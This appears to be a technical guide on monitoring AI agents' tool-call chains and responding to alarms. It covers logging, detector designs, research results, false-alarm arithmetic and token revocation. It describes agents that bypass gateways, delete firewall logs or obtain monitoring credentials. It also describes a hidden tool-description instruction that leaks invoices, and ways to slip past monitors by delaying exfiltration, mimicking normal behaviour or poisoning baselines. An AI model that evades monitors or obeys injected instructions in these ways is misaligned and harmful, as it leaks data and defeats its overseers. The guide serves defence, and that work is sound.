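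Some traffic never reaches the gateway. Datadog found agents that bypassed the approved gateway and contacted model providers such as OpenAI directly. That gateway handled calls to models, but an agent that can open its own network connections can bypass a tool gateway in the same way. Attackers can also compromise the software a gateway runs on. In March 2026, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that many applications use to relay requests to models. Levine and colleagues therefore advise recording gateways and their versions in an inventory of each agent's components.

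Delayed jobs outlast the call that created them. Under MCP's Tasks extension, a server can answer a tool call with a handle that the client later uses to request the result. If the logging software stores the handle with the original trace ID, an investigator can connect a midnight export to a ticket from the afternoon. Without the handle in its log entry, a job that runs under the database's own account looks like routine maintenance.

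When someone uses a stolen token, the resource server may hold the only record. Comparing its log with the agent's can reveal the theft, because the thief's calls appear only in the server's log, while a misled agent's calls appear in both. This comparison would help a responder decide whether to revoke a token or stop the agent. However, it requires the agent's log to be complete, and a script that contacts the server directly would also leave an entry only in the server's log.

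### What the six agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance issued in May 2026 by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It asks operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including user prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. It also asks them to log changes to identities and privileges, the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved. For developers, it recommends a unified audit log of exchanges between agents, human-readable tool results, and a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, which would rule out the shared ai-service account.

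The guidance also says that agents should have no write access to the logs and that a person should approve any request to delete one. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The risk is realistic, given that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool in July.

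The agencies recommend checking agents' reports against system logs, but they do not specify a record format or a shared identifier. Two organisations could therefore follow all of this advice and still be unable to join their logs. The agencies also acknowledge that full logs are large, repetitive and hard to search. They propose "storage-efficient logging methods" but do not describe them.

### The privacy cost of arguments and responses

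A log that records every argument and response also copies customer data, often to a place where more people can read it. When Datadog reviewed traces from its own agents, it found email addresses and other personal data in both prompts and answers. OpenTelemetry's default is nearly the opposite of the agencies' advice. Under its conventions, developers should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the operator opts in, because this content is sensitive and expensive to store.

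An operator who opts in can put the content in the trace, but OpenTelemetry considers this best suited to settings such as testing. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference in the trace. An analyst could then follow the support agent's chain without reading any customer's record, and request the contents of the export only if the chain looked suspicious. The separate store can also have its own access rules and an earlier deletion date than the trace.

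Operators can save log space without losing evidence by removing repeated text. In the traces Datadog analysed for a 2026 report, 69% of all input tokens came from system prompts, the standing instructions that an application gives its model. An operator could avoid keeping most of that text by storing each version of the instructions once and referring to it by number.

Software can also replace values with summaries before it writes the record. For the unusual chain, "4,000 customer records" and "attachment sent to a domain the agent has never contacted" might be enough to raise an alarm without logging any customer's name. Masking should cover credentials in particular, though the agent may still need to pass the real ones to an authorised tool.

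Logging summaries instead of the content makes it harder to prove where data went, and may make a detector perform worse. A keyed hash, a fingerprint that only the holder of a secret key can compute, recovers some of the evidence. If the exported file and the email attachment have the same fingerprint, they are the same file. An ordinary hash is a poor choice for short values such as email addresses, because anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Keyed hashes won't match if the agent changes even one character of the file before sending it.

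## How does a detector decide that a call chain is unusual?

Once the logs share an identifier, software can examine a whole call chain instead of one call at a time. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes two basic approaches. Misuse detection searches for known attack patterns. Anomaly detection searches for departures from a baseline of normal behaviour, so it can find an attack that nobody has described, but it also flags harmless work that is new.

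A detector's timing matters as much as its accuracy, because it can stop an email from being sent only if it checks the call before the call runs. A detector that analyzes the finished session can only flag the email after it has been sent.

### Rules about where data may go

The simplest detector is a handwritten rule, such as one that raises an alarm if the agent reads private data and then contacts an outside recipient. The rule can run before each call and needs no history, but someone has to label which tools return private data and which can send data out. *MCP-38* lists this read-then-send chain among the common forms of data theft, along with some that the rule would miss. For example, an agent can write private data to a log that the attacker reads later, or combine many harmless details into a sensitive profile.

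In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) propose a more exact version, which blocks a pending network call if it carries sensitive data that the agent read within the previous five calls. That limit is half of ChainWatch's ten-call window, and an agent that waited longer before sending the data would get past this rule. A separate rule would warn a person when sensitive data moves between two or more servers. ChainWatch is a design whose performance nobody has yet measured. Narayan and colleagues traced five published attacks through it by hand, using illustrative values, so the exercise cannot show how many attacks it would catch or how often it would block normal work.

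A scenario that Microsoft published in June 2026 is a hard test for such rules. A finance team's agent answers questions about suppliers using three tools the team has approved. They let it query a database of approved suppliers, send email, and call an outside "enrichment" server that checks bank details. Then a developer hides an instruction in the enrichment tool's description, the text that tells the agent how to use the tool. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent fetches the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarises them and adds the summary to its enrichment call as an extra parameter. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker, and the agent never exceeds its permissions.

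The table applies three data-flow rules to this scenario.

| Rule | Ordinary supplier check | Check with hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Block private data sent to an unapproved server | Allowed | Allowed, because the team approved the server |
| Block private data sent to any outside server | Blocked, because the server needs bank details | Blocked |
| Let the enrichment server receive bank details only | Allowed | Blocked, if the gateway recognises the invoice data |

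Only the third rule separates the two cases, and it depends on recognising invoice data in a summary. Searching the call for text copied from the invoices might fail because the agent has reworded it. The gateway could instead label everything the agent sends after reading invoices as invoice data. This works even when the agent rewords the data, but it would also block an analyst who asks about an unpaid invoice and then checks the supplier's bank details in the same session.

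The gateway could also reject any parameter that was not in the tool definition the team approved. This would stop the attack as Microsoft describes it, but an attacker could still put the summary in an existing text field. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) showed a similar weakness in tests of MCP tools, where limits on destinations did not stop data from leaving inside authorised requests.

Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions. A gateway that blocked calls to any tool with an unreviewed description would have prevented this leak before the agent read an invoice. It would also interrupt the finance team after every harmless update to a description.

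### Baselines built from the order of calls

A baseline can catch chains that nobody thought to write a rule against. Forrest and colleagues built theirs from system calls, which are requests a program makes to its operating system, such as to open or read a file. They ran sendmail, a mail program, on 112 test messages and recorded which calls followed which within a short sliding window. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the baseline had only about 1,500 entries.

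They illustrate the method with this normal run:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

For each call, the software records which calls come one, two and three places later. If a new run has `open` instead of `mmap` in fourth place, four of its pairs are missing from the baseline. For example, `open` never came directly after `open` in the normal run. A run of *L* calls, compared up to *k* places ahead, contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs. With *L* = 8 and *k* = 3, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

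When Forrest and colleagues compared ten runs of other programs with the sendmail baseline, about 5% to 32% of the pairs mismatched. The method also detected several known attacks on sendmail. They analysed the runs afterwards, but the comparison is simple enough to do while a program is running.

A support agent's calls vary more than sendmail's. The method also ignores arguments, so it cannot distinguish an email to a customer from an email to a thief. One occurrence is enough to make a pair normal, so if the agent once emailed an outside address after reading a record, the baseline would accept that pair every time.

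Counting how often each pair occurs solves this last problem. Suppose the company has logs of 1,000 sessions in which the support agent read a customer record, and counts what the agent did next. A call with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits.

| Call after a record read | Sessions | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the ticket | 950 | 0.950 | 0.07 bits |
| Document read | 49 | 0.049 | 4.35 bits |
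| Email | 1 | 0.001 | 9.97 bits |

Each additional bit halves the probability, so the email is about as unlikely as ten heads in a row from a fair coin. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single email, and the true surprise could plausibly be anywhere from about 7.5 to 15 bits.

A call that never appeared in the logs has an estimated probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count. If the company adds one to each of the four counts (reply, document read, email and export), an export that has never followed a record read gets a probability of 1/1,004, or 9.97 bits of surprise. The email falls to 8.97 bits. The score of a very rare call depends partly on the number added.

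A detector also has to combine the scores along a chain. Just adding them up would eventually flag any long task. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a standard method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) to raise alarms during a run. CUSUM adds each new score to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative.

Suppose the support agent's detector scores only the calls after record reads, with an allowance of 2 bits and an alarm at 7.5. A single email takes the total to 7.97 and raises the alarm. A document read adds 2.35, so it takes four in a row. A normal reply brings the total back down.

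This kind of baseline needs a separate set of past sessions for each agent, which should be free of attacks. It can score a proposed call before the call runs. Its main weakness is that it measures rarity rather than harm. The company's legitimate defect notice would score as high as a leak, while a reply that included another customer's record would score only 0.07 bits.

In Microsoft's scenario, the result depends on how the detector names the calls. If "query database" covers both suppliers and invoices, the chain is just two queries and an enrichment call. If the two kinds of query had separate names, the invoice query would stand out. More specific names reveal more, but they also require more data and make more harmless calls look rare.

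### Measuring risk instead of rarity

A detector can also track how risky the agent's situation has become. The monitor in *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these three facts into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from one level to another. Before each call, the monitor uses these rates to calculate the probability of a violation within the next few steps and can block the call if the probability is too high.

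In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations. Its recall, the share of real attacks or violations that a detector flags, was 94.7%. The monitor also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs, a false positive rate of 11.8%. Each check took less than a microsecond.

The type of task may explain most of this result. Across all 357 runs, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging tasks. A detector that flagged every communication and data-handling task before its first call, and no others, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is nearly the same as the monitor's results.

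Dhodapkar and Pishori also acknowledge that their labels mostly reflect which tools the agent used and cannot show whether personal data had been removed from an email. This monitor could therefore mistake much of the support agent's ordinary work for a leak in progress.

### Templates built from past tasks

A template describes how a task normally proceeds and what information leads to each call. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds templates from the inputs, outputs and order of past calls in gateway logs, without needing the agent's prompts or reasoning.

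One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It records a patient's symptoms, analyses them and queries one or more departments. The detection software first arranges the agent's tools in levels, with the symptom tools before the departments. Departments on the same level may appear in any order. The software then splits each past run into short units, such as "symptoms, analysis, orthopaedics". A language model summarises similar units into a condition, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

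The software first checks the order of the steps in a new run, then their content. If the agent queries orthopaedics before recording any symptoms, the order is wrong. If it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order is normal but the content does not fit.

Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs each for this agent and a purchasing agent. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the rest had a familiar order but unsuitable content. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 141 of the clinic agent's 150 runs with an unfamiliar order and 148 of the 150 with unsuitable content. The same model without templates caught 120 and 113, respectively.

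About 97% of TraceAegis's alarms on the clinic agent were correct. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that splits runs into units, that share fell to 65%, because the resulting rules mixed several departments.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. Staff planted 140 abnormal paths, and TraceAegis found 132. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. A search for suspicious words could have missed this because the attack worked by changing the order of the steps. This result measures only recall, not how often the agent's normal work would have raised an alarm.

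Templates need many normal runs of each agent and access to the content of its calls. An attack that follows the usual order with plausible values can still pass. A leak in the original logs could also become part of the template, and later data would not remove it, because the method keeps every relationship it learns. The order check would probably flag the support agent's unusual chain, but it would probably flag the first defect notice too.

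TraceAegis evaluates a run after it has finished. A gateway could in principle check the order of calls before each new one, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Models that score a whole trajectory

A trajectory is the record of an agent's task, including the instruction and the steps taken so far. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a trajectory and identify the first step that went wrong. Half of their 63,484 examples were normal, and they made the abnormal half by inserting an error into a normal trajectory and having a language model continue from there.

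TrajAD achieved an F1 score of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model before this training. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. TrajAD identified the exact step and described the error adequately in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. The check runs after a fixed number of steps and can halt the agent before its next one, but it can't stop calls made between checks. After a halt, the agent can return to an earlier point and try again, which helps with a faulty calculation but can't undo a sent email.

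These results are weak evidence about detecting theft. The inserted errors made the agent fail its task, waste steps or continue when it should have stopped, but an agent that obeys a hostile ticket may do none of these things. TrajAD also reads the agent's written reasoning, which a gateway may not have.

A much smaller model might be fast enough to check every call. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a Siamese recurrent autoencoder, which has two branches. One converts the task description into 128 numbers. The other reads the agent's steps, or trajectory, in order, compresses them into another 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the steps from them. Training brings the two sets of numbers closer together when the task and trajectory match and pushes them apart when they don't. An unsuitable trajectory should then end up far from its task, and a badly ordered one should be hard to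 reconstruct.

Advani's model performed best when trained both to match tasks with trajectories and to reconstruct steps. It reached an F1 score of 0.92 on validation data, compared with 0.82 when trained only on matching and 0.75 when trained only on reconstruction. An earlier attempt that averaged the steps and ignored their order scored below 0.70, because averaging obscured small numbers of abnormal steps.

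The final test used two collections of trajectories in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three unsuitable steps, such as closing the music app halfway through a music task. Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other. It also flagged 86% of 3,802 attack trajectories from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark. That test contained no harmless trajectories, so it could not measure false positives, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 for trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten, probably because 128 numbers cannot hold all the details of a long task.

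A check took 32 milliseconds on a GPU and 161 on a CPU, while the language models that Advani tested through online services took 557 to 735. The check is fast enough to run between calls, but Advani scored complete trajectories, so its accuracy on partial ones is unknown. If an agent writes out its plan in advance, the model could check the plan before the first call. However, the plan would not include steps the agent adds later after reading an instruction in a ticket.

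### Language models as overseers

A general-purpose language model can assess a call chain without training on the agent's past behaviour. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to oversee groups of agents. It turns traces into a graph, with agents and tools as points and messages and calls as links. Language models check each part of the graph for problems such as injected instructions, and the software compares paths through the graph with a library of known attack paths. A model drafts this library from the system's configuration, and security experts revise it.

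He et al. decided against treating every unfamiliar path as an attack because this would cause too many false alarms. If a path looks suspicious but its content seems normal, the software refers it to a person.

SentinelAgent was tested on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose group of agents. In the email assistant, attack paths overlapped with normal ones because both led from an incoming message to an automatic reply. SentinelAgent therefore also checked whether the message contained instructions and whether the recipient was authorised. It detected the attacks that He and colleagues had prepared, but two case studies cannot establish a recall or false positive rate.

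Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a simpler overseer by asking Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to judge each step on its own. It caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs, taking 588 milliseconds per step. When shown the last three actions, it caught 57.9% of violations but flagged 47.1% of safe runs. A more capable model might do better. Their tool-based labels may also count some harmless emails as violations.

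An overseer can judge a call before it runs if the gateway holds the call until the verdict arrives. But the overseer has to read the same tickets and documents as the agent, so a hostile instruction in them might mislead it too. He et al. do not address this problem because they assume that nobody has compromised the overseer.

### Does order or content reveal an attack?

These methods combine order and content in different proportions, so it is hard to tell which matters more. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared the two directly.

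Zavrak represented each session as a graph whose points are tool calls. One kind of link joins consecutive calls. Another joins two calls when text from the beginning of the earlier call's response appears in the later call's arguments, which suggests that data moved between them. For each call, the detector received either metadata or content. The metadata were the tool's name, the length of the response and a number calculated from the arguments. For the content, a language model converted the arguments and the response into 768 numbers that reflect their meaning.

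Zavrak's main data were 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacks from RAS-Eval, the benchmark that Advani also used. They covered 80 tasks, such as managing files and searching the web. Of the attacks, 82% altered both the inputs and the outputs of tools, 11% altered only the outputs, and 7% altered only the inputs.

Zavrak trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to help decide when to stop training, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless session. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

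A graph network, which passes information along the links between calls, scored only 0.640 with metadata alone but 0.917 with content. The table compares the network with other detectors that used content.

| Detector using content | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Neural network without links | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
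| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

XGBoost, a simple method that combines many decision trees, had the highest AUROC, ahead of the more elaborate networks. Its inputs were the average and maximum of each content number across the session, which were informative but didn't include the order of the calls. The links in the graph added little.

The scores depended heavily on how Zavrak divided the data. When sessions from the same task could appear in both training and testing, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898. A detector can then score well by recognising which tools belong to which task, without learning anything about attacks. With content, the same change raised a graph network's score from 0.891 to 0.992.

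Published results for other detectors may therefore overstate how well they work on new tasks. For example, TrajAD's main test used new trajectories from familiar tasks. When Liu and colleagues left one subject area out of training, detection in that area barely changed, but the share of errors located correctly fell from 53% to 38%. This problem may matter less to a company whose agent repeats the same few jobs, although its baseline is least reliable when the agent starts a new job.

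Attacks that changed only inputs were the hardest to detect. In one of Zavrak's runs, the graph network caught 36.8% of them (21 of 57), compared with 81.8% of attacks that changed only outputs and 86.9% of those that changed both. The 36.8% figure is imprecise because the sample is small, but a low rate is plausible because replacing one file path or address with another alters very little of a call's content. For example, a misled support agent might replace a customer's address with a thief's.

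The results were also weaker on ATBench, a collection of 999 sessions with more than 2,000 different tools. The best detector there scored 0.784, caught 61.3% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of harmless sessions. Most ATBench sessions had only a few calls, and the attacks were subtler.

The RAS-Eval attacks all targeted one language model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so a detector might partly have learned to recognise that model's writing style. The detector also needed examples of attacks, which most companies lack. With 10% of the labels, a graph network's AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.800, and training it first on harmless sessions lowered the score further, to 0.686.

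This study doesn't show that the order of calls is useless, because most of the attacks changed what the tools received or returned without adding steps, so the order contained little evidence. The support agent's unusual chain, by contrast, adds an export and an outside email. A chain that reaches a new system changes the metadata even if every argument looks ordinary. TraceAegis caught most of its runs with an unfamiliar order, but Liu and colleagues had created those runs to break the usual order. Each test favours the kind of information its attacks change. A fair comparison would need attacks that add calls to new systems, along with harmless new tasks that do the same.

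The session graph might also miss the most important link in the support agent's chain. Zavrak's software ignores responses longer than 1,000 characters when it looks for data moving between calls, because long texts produce false matches. An export of 4,000 customer records would be longer than that.

### Reaching a verdict in time

Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after the last call, which suits audits and investigations better than blocking. In the example log, the support agent's session ran from 10:00 to 10:20, and the export happened four seconds after the session began. A detector that waited for the session to end would start almost 20 minutes after the export. At 5 calls a second, the agent could make about 6,000 more calls in that time. The company would also have to define when a session ends, because the current version of MCP no longer does.

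Checking each call can also be too slow. At 5 calls a second, the support agent sends its email 600 milliseconds after reading the ticket. If an overseer takes 588 milliseconds to check each call and the agent does not wait for the result, the overseer finishes checking the ticket read just before the agent sends the email, but finishes checking the export 188 milliseconds after.

Making every call wait would prevent this, but it would slow the agent from 5 calls a second to about 1.3. It might be better to hold only the calls that send, delete or pay for something. A simple rule can identify those calls almost instantly, and the overseer can then examine the chain that led to them. The support agent would pause once, for just over half a second, before sending its email.

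A detector built for finished sessions could also score unfinished ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes PrefixGuard, which scores unfinished sessions without calling a language model during the run. Early verdicts may be less accurate because the first few calls contain less evidence. The weak results on ATBench's short sessions are consistent with this, although the attacks in ATBench also differed in other ways.

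A late verdict can still be useful if the attacker keeps coming back, as the Drift thieves did.

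## How often are alarms false, and when should one revoke a token automatically?

Suppose the software company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, and 10 of those sessions contain an attack. Suppose also that the company's detector is as accurate as the XGBoost model in Zavrak's main test, with a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1%. It flags about 9 of the 10 attacks, but it also raises about 709 false alarms on the other 9,990 sessions, so only about 1.3% of the alarms are real.

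If an analyst spends 10 minutes on each alarm, one day's alarms take about 120 hours to review, which is a day's work for 15 people. A real alarm could wait in the queue for hours. Revoking a token at every alarm would remove the queue but interrupt 709 harmless sessions a day.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

The base rate is the share of sessions that contain an attack, and people tend to forget it when they judge an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the mistake with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones.

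Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real, where *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate:

share real = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For the company, the share of alarms that are real is 0.000927 / (0.000927 + 0.070929), or 1.3%. Better recall hardly helps, since catching all 10 attacks would raise the share only to 1.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one false alarm per 1,080 harmless sessions.

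Axelsson reached a similar result for a small computer network of the 1990s. He assumed 100,000 events a day, of which two were intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false alarm rate of only about 1 in 100,000 events for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

A target of half the alarms being true may be too low. In a longer version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most people have stopped trusting an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false. He found no such experiments with security staff, so the exact limit for them is uncertain.

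The figure of ten attacks a day is an assumption and is probably high for most companies. With one attack a day, only about 0.13% of the alarms would be real. The target is also stricter for a detector that checks every call. If a session has 20 calls and the errors are independent, the detector can raise a false alarm on only about 1 call in 21,500 to keep the false positive rate at 0.09% per session.

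### Why test results look better

About 86% of the sessions in Zavrak's main data were attacks, whereas at the company harmless sessions far outnumber attacks. The table applies the same two error rates to both mixtures.

| | Zavrak's main data | The company's day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked sessions | 3,797 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 605 | 9,990 |
| True alarms | 3,520 | 9 |
| False alarms | 43 | 709 |
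| Share of alarms that are real | 98.8% | 1.3% |

The false positive rate varied across Zavrak's three runs with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. One standard deviation either way would give the company between 400 and 1,020 false alarms a day. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more attacks, and Zavrak does not report the recall at a false positive rate of 0.09%.

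Zavrak had too few harmless sessions to confirm a false-alarm rate below 0.09%. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes about 3,200 harmless sessions without a single false alarm. Zavrak had 605 and tested on only some of them.

Zavrak also cites a much worse false positive rate, 66.7%, for a detector that reads OpenTelemetry traces. The figure comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026). Zavrak lists the detector as XGBoost or a random forest, but Del Rosario fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters. The test used only 30 traces, and the model labelled 10 of the 15 harmless ones "malicious". With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 85%.

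The model labelled the other five harmless traces "suspicious", so it cleared none of the harmless traces. It labelled 9 of the 15 real attacks "malicious" and the other 6 "suspicious". A harmless trace was therefore slightly more likely than an attack to be labelled "malicious", and an operator who investigated both labels would have investigated every trace.

Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model had apparently learned to treat any series of steps as suspicious. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it as a routine report, the model flagged this as data theft. Del Rosario then added instructions saying that most business workflows are harmless, along with an example of such a report labelled as harmless, but the scores did not change. He recommends human review and advises against automatic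 blocking with this model. He proposes retraining it, but his target is only a false positive rate below 35%. A 35% rate would mean about 3,500 false alarms a day at the company.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that tested detectors on mistakes instead of attacks. Groups of agents solved escape-room puzzles in which every action has a known correct result. The study ran 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of which were wrong. The best detector trained on fully labelled examples was again XGBoost, with an AUROC of 0.88. The best score was 0.80 when the training data included only 5% of the labelled errors, 0.70 when it included only normal actions, and 0.60 when the detector had no labels. A company with few recorded attacks may get results closer to the lower scores.

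Ma and colleagues set each detector's alarm threshold using the true number of errors in the test data, which a company would not know in practice. Even with that help, their published scores imply that XGBoost caught about 59% of the wrong actions and flagged about 9% of the correct ones. If those false alarms were independent, a harmless session of 20 actions would have about an 85% chance of at least one. Wrong answers to puzzles may be harder or easier to detect than data theft, so the rates for attacks may differ.

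### Raising the share of real alarms

A company can increase the share of alarms that are real by running the detector only where an attack could do serious harm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily sessions read customer records and then send something outside, and all 10 attacks are among them. At the same error rates, the detector would produce about 35 false alarms and 9 real ones, so 21% of its alarms would be real. Its false positive rate would probably be higher in this group, because the harmless sessions here are the ones that most resemble a leak. The company would also miss any attack that took a different form.

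Requiring a second detector to confirm each alarm would also help. If both detectors had the same error rates and their errors were independent, about 50 false alarms and 8.6 real ones would remain, so about 15% of the alarms would be real. But detectors that use the same log tend to make the same errors. For example, both would probably flag the company's defect notice as a leak.

Different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* combines measures of an agent's activity, scores for the quality of its work, and findings from two services, one that looks for unusual requests to the cloud and one that looks for exposed personal data. It advises operators to collect all of these in one place so they can check them against each other.

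### When the model, tools or tasks change

A detector's error rates apply to the agent it was tested on, and that agent may soon change. Suppose the company gives the support agent a translation tool, which it uses in 5% of sessions. If all the agents use the tool at this rate and the detector flags any tool missing from its baseline, the company gets 500 extra false alarms a day.

Replacing the language model can have the same effect even if the tools stay the same. Each of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested had its own pattern of mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 picked the genuine clue over a decoy only 46% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so almost every time. DeepSeek-R1 never made a planning error, but GPT-5.4 got about a third of its planning steps wrong. A detector using a baseline built from one model's sessions could therefore flag another model's ordinary behaviour and miss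 behaviour that is unusual for that model.

The AUROC of one language model used as a detector also varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model ran the agents. Detectors trained on labelled errors varied less, but their training data included actions from those same models. Ma and colleagues warn that detectors may perform worse with new models and settings, although they did not measure this by training on one model and testing on another.

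AWS advises operators to build a baseline for each agent before turning on alarms, using measures that suit the agent's job. It suggests tracking the volume of outgoing email and how often the agent retrieves other customers' data for a support agent, and the commands run and the rate of code changes for a programming agent. AWS also recommends baselines that adjust to normal variation, which would gradually come to include the translation tool. An informed attacker can imitate normal behaviour or, as Axelsson notes, train a self-learning detector to treat an attack as normal.

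It is sensible to keep a separate baseline for each version of the agent, and to suspend automatic revocation after a change until the company has measured the false positive rate again. Collecting those 3,200 harmless sessions would take less than eight hours at 10,000 sessions a day, but about a month at 100 a day. During that month, the company could still hold the agent's riskiest calls for review.

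### When revoking is better than waiting

When an alarm goes off, the company can revoke the token at once or let the agent continue while an analyst checks. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the harm that an attack would do during the check, and *C* the cost of revoking a harmless agent's token. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and revoking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Revoking is cheaper when

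*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

*L* includes only the harm that revocation could still prevent. An email that has already gone out counts on neither side.

The table compares two agents during a 10-minute check, using invented costs. The first looks up product manuals for employees and cannot change or send anything. The second can make four payments of $5,000 in that time, and the company could not recover them.

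| Agent | Harm during the check | Cost of a wrong revocation | Revoke if the alarm is more likely to be real than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads manuals | $50 | $200 | 80% |
| Makes payments | $20,000 | $200 | 1.0% |

The company's alarms are real 1.3% of the time. That rate is far too low to justify revoking the token of the agent that reads manuals, but just high enough for the agent that makes payments, because waiting has an expected cost of $258 and revoking has an expected cost of $197.

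The Drift theft showed that reading data can be as harmful as making payments. If the first agent could read customer records and a thief could use them to do $20,000 of damage in 10 minutes, the agent's threshold would also be 1%.

The case for automatically revoking the payment agent's token depends on how common attacks are. If they were half as common as the company believes, an alarm would have only a 0.65% chance of being real, and waiting would be cheaper. The formula also treats each alarm separately. If all 10,000 sessions belonged to payment agents, automatic revocation would prevent about $185,000 of theft a day but cause 709 wrong revocations, which would cost about $142,000 at $200 each. At that volume, each wrong revocation would cost more than $200, because suppliers would go unpaid and employees would look for ways around the detector.

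### Responses short of revocation

The company has cheaper options than revoking the token. The table shows how they would affect the support agent.

| Response | What the agent can still do | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | Everything, at one call every 10 seconds | Customers wait longer |
| Hold risky calls | Read tickets and draft replies | Outgoing email waits for the check |
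| Require approval | Anything that an employee approves | Employees spend time on each request |
| Pause the agent | Nothing until someone resumes it | The task stops but keeps its place |
| Revoke the token | Nothing that needs the token | Someone has to restore access, and the task may start over |

Slowing the agent works best against harm that builds up call by call. Slowing the support agent from its usual 5 calls a second to one every 10 seconds would reduce the calls it makes during a 10-minute check from 3,000 to 60. Holding outgoing email would prevent the first leak, but slowing the agent would not, because the four calls of the unusual chain would still finish in about half a minute.

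Frequent approval requests, like frequent false alarms, can make people careless. An employee who has approved hundreds of harmless emails may approve the next one without reading it. Each request should show what is unusual, such as 4,000 customer records going to an address the agent has never contacted. The company should require approval only for calls that are both rare and hard to undo.

Revocation is the only response that also works against a thief with a copied token. The first four usually depend on the gateway or the agent's own software, so the thief can get around them.

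The best response therefore depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Suppose that holding the payment agent's payments costs $10 when the alarm is false, and that half of all attackers would bypass the gateway. Holding payments during a real attack would then leave an expected loss of $10,000. Holding payments is cheaper than revocation when the alarm has less than about a 1.9% chance of being real. The company should therefore hold payments at 1.3%, but revoke the token if better evidence raises the probability to 21%.

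### Automatic action or a person's decision

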